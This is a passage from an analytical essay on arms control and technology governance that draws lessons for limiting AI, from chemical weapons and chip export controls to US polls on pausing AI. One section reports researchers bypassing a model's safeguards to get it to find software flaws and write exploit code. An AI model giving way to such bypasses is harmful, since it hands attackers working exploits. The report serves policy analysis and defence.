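European supporters of the protocol did not expect visits to prove compliance, but thought they would make cheating harder because a state could no longer hide a weapons programme inside a declared vaccine plant, as the Soviet Union had done. That is a reasonable argument, and in Coe and Vaynman's model even a modest chance of detection can be enough. But the same fermenter can make vaccine one month and a weapon the next, and its operators can clean it in between. The United States concluded that an inspection that found nothing would create false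 confidence. Its refusal ended the negotiations, and the convention still has no inspectors.

### Why chemical companies said yes

Chemical companies also had trade secrets, but their American trade association helped shape the Chemical Weapons Convention and lobbied the Senate to ratify it.

The convention penalizes countries that stay out by banning members from trading certain chemicals with them and restricting trade in others. The American chemical industry estimated that it could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States did not join. Barrett recommends this kind of penalty, and the biological protocol had nothing comparable.

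Inspections could also be narrow. The convention lists the chemicals that matter, and many are either rare in civilian industry or relevant only in large amounts. Inspectors can bring an instrument whose software compares a sample with a library of banned and restricted chemicals and shows only the matches, so the rest of a company's recipe stays secret. Companies and governments tested such inspections before the convention was finished and proposed changes to its rules. Public opinion probably also mattered, because the chemical industry had a poor reputation and little to gain by appearing to defend nerve gas.

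The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better record than the Biological Weapons Convention, but not all of the difference can be due to its inspectors. Governments agreed to inspections for the weapons that were easier to inspect. A military stockpile of chemical weapons usually runs to hundreds or thousands of tonnes, while a biological programme can start from a vial.

### Destroying the stockpiles, and Syria

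Eight states declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, mostly Russian and American, and destroyed them all under OPCW supervision. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, 11 years after the final deadline. Burning or neutralising old munitions near American towns was slow, costly and unpopular. The other members tolerated the delay because inspectors could see the work continuing.

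Inspectors could count only the chemical weapons that states declared. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile, someone used a Soviet-designed nerve agent against a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility.

Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in August and the United States threatened air strikes. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and let ships carry them away for destruction. This was a large gain, and the threat of force helped produce it. But the government kept some of its capability. International investigators found it responsible for further attacks, including a sarin attack that killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun in 2017.

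Russia protected Syria in the Security Council and in late 2017 vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate. Members of the chemical convention could still act by a vote among themselves, where Russia has no veto. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to give the OPCW the power to name those responsible for attacks, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office. The United States bombed Syrian targets in 2017, and again in 2018 with Britain and France. None of this forced the Syrian government to give up the rest of its weapons. Inspectors gained proper access only after rebels overthrew the government in December 2024.

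Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects another of a violation can demand a "challenge inspection" with as little as 12 hours' notice, and the accused state cannot refuse, according to Wasil and colleagues. No member used this right in the convention's first 25 years, even against Syria. Governments may have feared that inspectors would find nothing, or that the accused state would retaliate by demanding an inspection of one of their own bases.

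Inspectors made a clear difference to what the world knew. The Soviet biological programme ran for about 15 years after the ban before a defector confirmed it, while investigators identified Syria as a user of chemical weapons within about three years of its joining the Chemical Weapons Convention. Punishment differed much less. The Soviet Union received almost none, and Syria lost some voting rights and a few military installations.

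### Cluster munitions and the cost of leaving out the major powers

Russia could not block the votes on Syria because the convention does not require consensus. Norway also avoided a consensus requirement when it negotiated a new treaty on cluster munitions, which scatter dozens or hundreds of small bombs. Many of these do not explode on landing and can kill civilians years later. Talks in the UN forum on conventional weapons, which works by consensus, made no progress in 2006. Norway then invited willing governments to Oslo, where 46 agreed in February 2007 to finish a treaty by the end of 2008. In May 2008, 107 states adopted a ban on nearly all cluster munitions. A similar process had produced the 1997 landmine ban.

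By working outside the UN forum, the Oslo group was able to agree on a strict text quickly. Members have since destroyed all the stockpiles they declared, nearly 1.5 million cluster munitions holding about 179 million small bombs. The ban also had some influence in countries that did not join. The last American manufacturer stopped production in 2016, citing falling orders and the political climate.

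The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Oslo treaty on cluster munitions. In 2011 some of them backed a weaker agreement in a UN forum that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. Around 50 states, many of them members of the Oslo treaty, opposed it because it would have given legal cover to newer models. Their opposition defended the stricter rule but lost a chance to remove some old weapons from the largest arsenals. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions since 2022, and the United States began sending them to Ukraine in 2023.

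The two treaties also lost members because of the war. Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine convention in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. All five border Russia, which belongs to neither treaty, and they wanted mines to slow a possible invasion. They gave the required six months' notice and broke no rule. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending its participation in the landmine convention, although the treaty does not let a withdrawal take effect while the departing state is at war.

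A treaty without the major powers can therefore work well for states that do not expect to fight one of them. Humanitarian treaties still achieve something without those powers, since a destroyed munition cannot kill a farmer. Free riding does more damage when the danger comes from the most advanced producers. If 100 countries without frontier AI companies banned superintelligence, the ban would barely change the risk from the two or three countries able to build it, though it might deny them customers and add to political pressure. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons face the same choice between negotiating in a forum where any power can block agreement and accepting a treaty that the main powers can ignore.

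### What Chernobyl changed

Some people who doubt that rivals will otherwise agree on limits expect a disaster to change the rivals' minds. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until two days later, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. By 26 September the IAEA's members had adopted two conventions. One requires states to notify others of an accident that could spread significant radiation across borders, and the other sets up a system for requesting and providing help. The first entered into force a month later, whereas the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has still not entered into force after 30 years.

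Neither convention limits the technology, so states could keep building and running any reactor they liked, including Chernobyl's design. They gave up little by promising notification, because Sweden had just shown that other countries could detect a large release anyway. The nuclear powers also kept accidents with nuclear weapons out of the compulsory reporting requirement and offered to report them voluntarily. A convention on reactor safety followed in 1994, but it relies on states reviewing one another's reports and contains no penalties.

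Chernobyl suggests that agreements governments reach in a hurry will require little of them. But one disaster is weak evidence, and its circumstances help explain the result. Most governments with reactors wanted to keep them, and Soviet secrecy had done obvious, avoidable harm. A different accident might have led to demands for limits.

### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, took effect in 2011. It allowed the United States and Russia up to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 18 short-notice inspections a year each. Wasil and colleagues describe how verification broke down while the limits remained in force. Inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in August 2022. The United States declared Russia in breach in January 2023. The next month President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation,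 citing Western support for Ukraine, though both countries said they would respect the limits.

The treaty's expiry on 5 February 2026 ended more than half a century in which some agreed limit had nearly always applied to the two countries' long-range forces. Neither side had accused the other of secretly building beyond the limits. A dispute over a war ended the inspections, which suggests that even a treaty both sides find useful can fail because of a disagreement about something else. An AI agreement between the United States and China could be similarly vulnerable to a crisis over Taiwan.

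### Do nuclear precedents mislead?

Many proposals for governing AI borrow from this history, though critics think they should not. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field and collected the main objections, including that AI has private developers and commercial uses, that it changes quickly, and that software is easy to copy and hide. Governments also disagree about AI's dangers, whereas the atomic bomb's destructive power was clear after Hiroshima.

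Zaidi and Dafoe, who use the comparison themselves, add a difference that may matter more than these. Once a country can survive a first strike and still destroy its attacker, more warheads add little, which made ceilings acceptable to both superpowers. AI has no obvious level beyond which more capability stops being useful, so whoever is ahead gives up more by accepting a limit.

Hatz defends the comparison by arguing that most researchers use it to draw lessons, not to find a treaty to copy. They borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn what to avoid, and cite the Baruch Plan as evidence that governments can seriously consider radical ideas. One proposal, for example, adapts mutual assured destruction into a threat to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through superintelligence. Some differences between AI and nuclear weapons may also be manageable. Baker (2023), a work in the review,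 argues that verifying an AI treaty could become about as hard as verifying past nuclear treaties if inspectors concentrate on chips. Others answer that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation.

The review cannot show how useful the analogy is, because it included only works that drew on the nuclear case and made recommendations from it. Researchers who found the comparison useless had less reason to write such works. Hatz is right that a failed policy can hold lessons for a different technology, but the lessons depend on why it failed. If the Baruch Plan failed because the country in the lead asked its rival to reveal its secrets first, a similar AI proposal would probably meet the same response. If it failed because Stalin wanted a bomb whatever the terms, it is weak evidence of what China's leaders would accept today.

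The same test applies to the successes. Safeguards accounting depends on a material that inspectors can weigh, so it would carry over to chips better than to software. The non-proliferation bargain depended on two superpowers that were each secure enough to settle for a shared monopoly. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, cites the missile agreements of the 1970s as proof that bitter rivals can cooperate. They can, but those rivals already had enough weapons to destroy each other, and neither expected to win outright by building the next missile.

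## Case histories: rules made without a treaty

Governments took years to negotiate the treaties on CFCs and chemical weapons. Scientists, engineers, export officials and legislators have often made rules for new technologies faster, because they needed fewer people's consent. But none of them could bind everyone able to use the technology, and sometimes they could not bind the people it was most important to restrain.

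### The biologists' pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some worried that an altered microbe might escape and give people cancer. Many leading researchers stopped their experiments. In 1974 a US National Academy of Sciences committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments until scientists understood the hazards. In February 1975 about 140 scientists, lawyers, journalists and officials met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that research should resume with restrictions, and American guidelines soon included much of their advice.

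Vermeer quotes Berg's later statement that all academic and industrial laboratories observed the pause. Berg had led the call for it, and his claim is hard to check because nobody inspected the laboratories, but it is plausible. The field was small, the pause lasted less than a year, and companies were not yet selling products made this way. A biologist who experimented in secret would also have gained little, because scientists earn credit for a discovery by publishing it.

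Weapons scientists do not need to publish. Five Soviet delegates attended the Asilomar conference and joined the consensus while their government was expanding its secret biological weapons programme.

The United States began loosening its rules in 1979, and within a few years they exempted most experiments. Tests had suggested that the weakened bacteria used in laboratories were less dangerous than people had feared. Biologists were also lobbying against stricter laws, and companies were preparing to sell insulin made by engineered bacteria. The evidence and the commercial pressure both favored looser rules, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

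The pause's organisers wanted it to last only until they understood the risk, so loosening the rules did not mean it had failed. Biologists could study that risk with ordinary experiments. A similar pause in AI would need a test that most researchers accepted as evidence of safety, but Vermeer observes that researchers do not yet agree on the dangers.

### Edited embryos

By 2013 biologists had a much more precise editing tool, CRISPR-Cas9, which could change the DNA of a human embryo and of all that person's descendants. Scientists publicly asked their colleagues not to start pregnancies with edited embryos until there was agreement on how to do it safely and ethically. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui ignored this request and used edited embryos to try to produce babies resistant to HIV. Other researchers knew about the project and did not stop it, which is one reason Vermeer calls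 the case a failure of governance.

China had no specific law against implanting an edited embryo when He Jiankui did so, so a court convicted him of practising medicine illegally. In 2021 China made it a crime with a maximum sentence of seven years, which turned a norm among scientists into law within the country.

Scientists again called for a worldwide moratorium in 2019, but this time many of their leading colleagues thought it unnecessary. Reports from the national academies and the World Health Organization listed conditions that clinical trials should meet, rather than strictly recommending a moratorium. Vermeer attributes the loss of consensus partly to ethics. The Asilomar participants argued mainly about safety, which experiments can help settle, but people who disagree about altering future generations may still disagree when they have all the facts.

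Breaking the norm also brings fewer rewards than breaking a limit on AI would. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can already have their embryos screened and choose an unaffected one, so the demand for editing is small.

### Why Internet standards hold

Engineers who design the Internet's basic protocols work through open bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). They publish proposals as "requests for comments", which anyone can criticise. The IETF cannot punish a company that ignores a standard, but companies follow its main standards anyway. The invented payoffs below show why. Two networks, A and B, each choose between standards X and Y, and can exchange traffic only if they choose the same one. Network A's payoff is listed first.

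| | B uses X | B uses Y |
|---|---|---|
| A uses X | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A uses Y | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

B would rather both used Y. But once A has chosen X, B gets 2 by also using X and nothing by using Y. The agreement enforces itself without inspectors, because a network that departs from the standard cuts itself off. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a state gains by breaking the agreement while the other keeps it.

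Domain names work in much the same way. ICANN, a non-profit organisation in California, coordinates the top level of the naming system so that an address leads to the same place everywhere. Companies, engineers and Internet users take part in its decisions, while governments mainly advise. The United States gave up its special oversight role in 2016. A country could set up a rival system, but its users would risk losing access to everyone else's websites.

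Governments can still ignore the parts of the arrangement that are not needed for a connection. Several use the standard protocols while blocking foreign websites at home. Vermeer notes that a different design for the naming system might have made such censorship harder, but by the time the problem was clear, a redesign would have been expensive.

The engineers also have some power. The IETF once refused an American request to change its protocols so that the government could intercept communications more easily, arguing that the change would harm security and privacy. It could refuse partly because the US government had deliberately left the design of standards to private bodies.

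Standards also spread slowly when early adopters pay most of the cost. In the 1990s, engineers published IPv6, which has far more Internet addresses than the old system, but about half of Google's users still connected without it in 2025.

AI companies could agree on a common format for reporting accidents for the same reason that networks agree on protocols. That reason does not apply to a limit on the size of training runs, because a company that exceeded the limit would not be cut off from anyone and would have a better model to sell.

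### Encryption, or controlling what people can copy

Governments had a near-monopoly on encryption until the 1970s, when academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. The US National Security Agency (NSA) feared losing its ability to read foreign messages. It tried to stop another federal agency from funding the research and warned a professional society that a conference on the subject would violate arms-export rules. After congressional hearings, the NSA began consulting academics in 1979, and they accepted a limited security review of research papers.

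That consensus broke down as the Internet grew. The government classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies could usually export it only in a weakened form or with a spare key for authorised officials. For much of the 1990s the usual limit for exported software was a 40-bit key, which has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley found such a key in three and a half hours using about 250 computers, so 40-bit keys were too weak for banks and online shops.

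Supporters of the encryption program PGP got around American export controls by printing its source code in books, which American free-speech law protected, then shipping the books to Europe and scanning them. In 1996 a report from the National Academies concluded that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm. Court cases weakened the controls further, and the government dropped most of them within a few years.

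The controls probably slowed the worldwide spread of strong encryption, according to Vermeer, but determined users, who were likely to worry the NSA most, could still obtain it. Some evidence also suggests that American software companies lost sales to foreign competitors. The weak versions outlasted the rule that had produced them. Engineers had built "export-grade" options into common standards, and researchers were still finding security holes linked to them in 2015 and, in radios used by emergency services, in 2023.

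### Controlling chips instead

Chips are much easier to control than code. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China. It has this leverage because American technology underlies the most advanced designs worldwide, according to the *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit trade. The United States imposes this restraint without China's agreement.

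American policy has moved in both directions, as summaries by the law firms Baker McKenzie and Greenberg Traurig make clear:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences required for advanced chips sent to China |
| October–November 2023 | Tighter limits, which also cover foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule sets up worldwide licensing for chips and for some model weights |
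| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce that rule |
| January 2026 | Applications to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200 become eligible for case-by-case review |
| May 2026 | Officials state that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still need licences |

The last entry responded to a gap that may have been open for a year. According to Quartz (2026), the question was whether Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to buy Nvidia's newest chips without licences after the 2025 announcement. The government maintained that the 2023 requirement had never lapsed, but a rule that buyers and sellers can misread for a year is a weak barrier.

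Chinese companies had another route that did not involve buying chips at all. They could rent computing power from data centres abroad.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Commerce Department closed part of this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The department's export-control bureau said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by using computers in third countries (BIS 2026).

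The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. It covers companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines the number of operations a chip performs with the precision of each one. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s.

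That is low by the standards of frontier AI. At typical efficiency, 760 H100s would need about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the training-run size at which California's AI law begins to apply. The rule also adds up the capacity of data centres that operators have linked to work as one. A Chinese company could run finished models at many small, separate sites, but it would struggle to train a large new model that way.

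Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for American-owned users, because officials think buyers there have passed chips on to China. It tightens control of hardware but repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights, which people can copy.

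Nvidia had already begun to limit rentals. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia requires its partners to keep at least 51 per cent of their business non-Chinese, and puts the black-market price of a rack of its B300 chips at $2.8 million. The ordinary price of renting a B300 fell by 7 per cent between the end of October and late November, to $7.19 an hour. A shortage for Chinese buyers and a surplus for everyone else would explain both prices, but AI companies' share prices also fell sharply that month, which may have reduced demand.

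### Smuggled chips and late models

Nobody knows exactly how many chips smugglers have taken into China. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, extrapolated from known cases and estimated that about 140,000 arrived in 2024, with a plausible range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the total through the end of 2025 at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing power.

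Trade records offer some evidence of smuggling. China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, but countries also sometimes classify the same shipment differently. C4ADS (2026) traced other routes, including purchases by Chinese universities.

The controls still have some value despite these large leaks. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies can use the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, counting smuggled chips, domestic ones and those rented abroad. The leading chip designers have supplied the equivalent of about 20 million in all, so China's share is around 14 per cent. Chinese companies have been willing to pay smugglers for more chips, so the share would probably be higher without the controls, though any figure would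 be a guess.

The newest evidence comes from people familiar with two Chinese companies, cited in the Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI missed the planned November release of its next flagship model, and the new rule could push the launch into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad.

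These sources are anonymous, and Moonshot's figure is a worst-case forecast. The chip rule cannot fully explain Z.AI's delay, because the model was late within days of the rule taking effect. One source partly blamed American companies, which had become better at preventing distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Z.AI has meanwhile released a smaller model and says a new design lets it perform like one about three or four times its size. If that is right, the chip shortage has slowed the company down but also led it to find ways to use fewer chips.

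Critics argue that controls only move development elsewhere. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, Muhammad Amir points out that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for Huawei phones within a year of the American restrictions. But analysts had already found 7-nanometre chips from SMIC in the summer of 2022, before the October controls, so the controls cannot have prompted that advance. Making phone chips is also weak evidence that China can make AI chips by the million. The critics' argument about incentives is stronger. Every restriction gives Chinese companies another reason to buy Chinese chips, and if China no longer needs American chips, the United States cannot use the threat of withholding them.

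### The order of June 2026

The United States has also applied export law to a finished model. On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version of the same system with fewer safeguards, to selected partners working on cyber defence. Three days later the government ordered it to cut off every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

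The government did not publish the order, but both sides have confirmed it. A US official told Bloomberg Law that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). More than 100 American companies and agencies regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). The government lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

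The two sides disagree about whether the order was justified. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic called the findings minor in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its later tests found that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). An unnamed official told Fox Business that the company had responded recklessly to the problem (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Outsiders cannot settle the question because Anthropic was judging its own product and the government never published its evidence.

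The legal basis is also uncertain. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* argues that it was most likely a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence. Officials have often used such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but never on this scale. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) notes that the order extended the law from transferring a technology to merely using it.

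The order led Anthropic to train a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses harmless requests more often. The company also promised officials earlier access to future models and began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious such bypasses are. The scale is closer to an Internet standard than to a limit, since every company gains from using the same one and none has to hold back a product.

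As a test of restraint, the episode shows only that a government can stop a company on its own territory within hours, without a treaty or a new law. The order covered the use of two models but left Anthropic free to develop others, and it did not apply to the foreign models that could find the same flaws.

### Do large markets set the world's rules?

Anthropic's difficulty in June resembles what the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect. A company that wants to sell in a large market must follow that market's rules, and if making separate versions is impractical or expensive, it follows them everywhere. An order meant for foreigners also affected Americans because Anthropic could not separate the two groups. Encryption companies, by contrast, could sell a strong version at home and a weak one abroad, so the rule split the market and foreign rivals could sell strong encryption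 abroad.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to anyone who puts a model on the European market, wherever they are based. Since August 2025 developers of new general-purpose models have had to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model's training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and its developer must also test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but the Commission could not impose them on these developers until August 2026. In November 2025 it proposed delaying the law's separate rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, by more than a year.

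American states have concentrated on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a first for a state.

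These duties should have effects beyond the jurisdictions that impose them. A safety framework published in California is public everywhere, and a developer that tests a model for the EU does not need to test it again for Brazil. The three states' rules also overlap, so a company can use one set of procedures to satisfy much of what they require.

Restraint is harder to export in this way. Suppose a company earns 25 units a year in Europe and 75 elsewhere. If European rules cost it 5, it will comply and keep the other 20. If Europe required it to hold back its best model worldwide, at a cost of 30 in sales elsewhere, it would do better to leave Europe. It might also offer Europeans a weaker model and sell the best one to everybody else. Meta's decision to withhold a model from the EU fits this reasoning, although one case cannot show how common such decisions will be.

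There is little evidence yet that such rules drive development abroad. The European penalties are only a few months old, and two of the state laws have not taken effect. A company that moved its researchers out of California would still have the same duties if it kept selling there. Companies have an interest in warning that they will leave, since the warning may lead to a weaker rule.

The larger gap is in what these laws cover. The European act applies when a company puts a model on the European market, so a Chinese company that sells only at home can train any model without violating it. The act also exempts military and national-security uses, so a European defence ministry can do the same.

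## Surveys and stated positions: who wants limits on AI

Polling suggests that most Americans want more restraint than these laws require. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8 per cent too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points.

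Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports almost the same result for February, when 63 per cent answered "too quickly". But 16 per cent of Pew's respondents were not sure, whereas nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave an opinion. This may be why only 19 per cent answered "about right" in Pew's survey, compared with 27 per cent in AP-NORC's (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

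Democrats' and Republicans' views on AI may be diverging. Around the start of June, YouGov (2026) found that 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76 and 54 per cent. Different methods could explain part of the change, but YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* also shows a growing divide. The share of liberals with that worry rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives stayed at about 45 per cent. President Trump has argued against slowing down, and some Republicans may have followed him. A partisan split would hurt a treaty more than an ordinary law, because a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

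### Worried, but how worried?

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73 per cent of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported another poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. Yet Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported that only 27 per cent of 3,008 registered voters surveyed in late May and early June thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct.

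These results are compatible, since people can worry about a disaster they consider unlikely. The 73 per cent figure therefore does not mean that three-quarters of the country expects a catastrophe.

Quinnipiac also found that 52 per cent of respondents worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so. Governments could address misuse partly by restricting what people do with AI, whereas the danger of losing control is the main argument for limiting how capable the systems become. People can therefore fear AI without supporting a pause.

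### Stop it, slow it or regulate it

Two news reports from September 2026 seem to contradict each other. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) covered a proposal in Congress that would also ban superintelligence. Eight days later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

Support for stopping AI depends heavily on the alternatives offered. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an AI Policy Institute survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, shows this most clearly. The institute advocates caution about AI and recruited respondents from opt-in online panels, so the exact percentages are somewhat suspect. Comparisons between questions are more useful, because the same people answered every question.

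The institute described a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proves them safe. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 to 17 per cent, but preferred mandatory safety and security standards to the ban by 66 to 21 per cent. Support for the ban was about two-thirds lower when respondents had a milder way to express concern.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against superintelligence, also found strong support for a pause. The range across these polls is wide:

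| Pollster or report | What respondents supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Not building AI smarter than humans until companies can show that they control it | 82% |
| Common Dreams | The bill to pause AI and ban superintelligence | 68% |
| Future of Life Institute | An immediate pause until developers prove safety | Just under two-thirds |
| AI Policy Institute | A temporary ban instead of no regulation | 63% |
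| Quinnipiac University Poll | Stopping until safety can be evaluated, one of four options | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute | A temporary ban instead of mandatory standards | 21% |

The 82 per cent figure comes from a question that only asked people whether they agreed or disagreed with a statement. Respondents tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable, and this one mentioned no drawbacks. It also set the limit at AI smarter than humans, which many people may think is far off, while the ban would have applied to the next model.

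Another 47 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents chose slowing down, so 77 per cent wanted to slow or stop. That poll and the AI Policy Institute's survey both suggest that a majority would accept slower progress, but that most of that majority would not choose a halt if strict rules were an option.

Opposition to superintelligence in particular seems firmer. Roussel and colleagues cite Future of Life Institute polling in which 64 per cent of Americans said nobody should develop it until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. They add that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated the result, which is valuable because a news agency does not campaign for a moratorium. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reported in October that over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent systems.

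### What happens when pollsters mention China

Most Americans choose caution on AI even when pollsters raise Trump's objection that a slowdown would benefit China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), a majority wanted stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. Gallup did not mention China but found that 80 per cent of adults would keep rules on safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent put speed first.

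These questions make caution easy to choose, because few people oppose being careful, and a lead that the country "might" lose is less alarming than a description of what China could do with it. In an older poll by America's New Majority Project, support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose to 33 per cent after respondents considered the threat of Chinese leadership. The group calls this a 14 per cent increase, apparently meaning percentage points. That was still a minority, but a president making the case every week could presumably persuade more people than a single question did.

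Many Americans also think China is already ahead in AI. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 31 per cent of men and 41 per cent of women considered China more advanced, while 18 per cent of men and 7 per cent of women named the United States. American companies have the most capable models, so a joint freeze would preserve an American lead that much of the public does not know about.

A treaty would limit China too, a condition these questions left out. The available evidence on public support for such a limit is thin and mixed. In the New Majority poll, 74 per cent did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI. The AI Policy Institute found 55 per cent in favour of coordinating with allies on standards and 26 per cent against. Of the 15 measures it compared by party, coordination drew the least support from both Democrats and Republicans. But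 in the Future of Life Institute's survey, international scientific organisations were among the top three choices for who should decide how advanced AI develops. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported a bipartisan majority for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons.

An earlier AI Policy Institute poll, reported by Time, came closest to the idea of worldwide restraint. Half of voters wanted the United States to use its lead to impose safety limits and strict tests that would stop every country from building powerful AI, while 23 per cent preferred to race China for a decisive advantage. But the United States would be imposing that restraint on others. None of these questions described a pause that China had accepted and inspectors would check, so they don't show how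 many Americans would support one.

*Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. In an earlier Ipsos survey, described in Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. Ipsos's Chinese sample is more urban and educated than the country as a whole. People who like current AI products can also want limits on future ones.

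### Companies that ask to be slowed down

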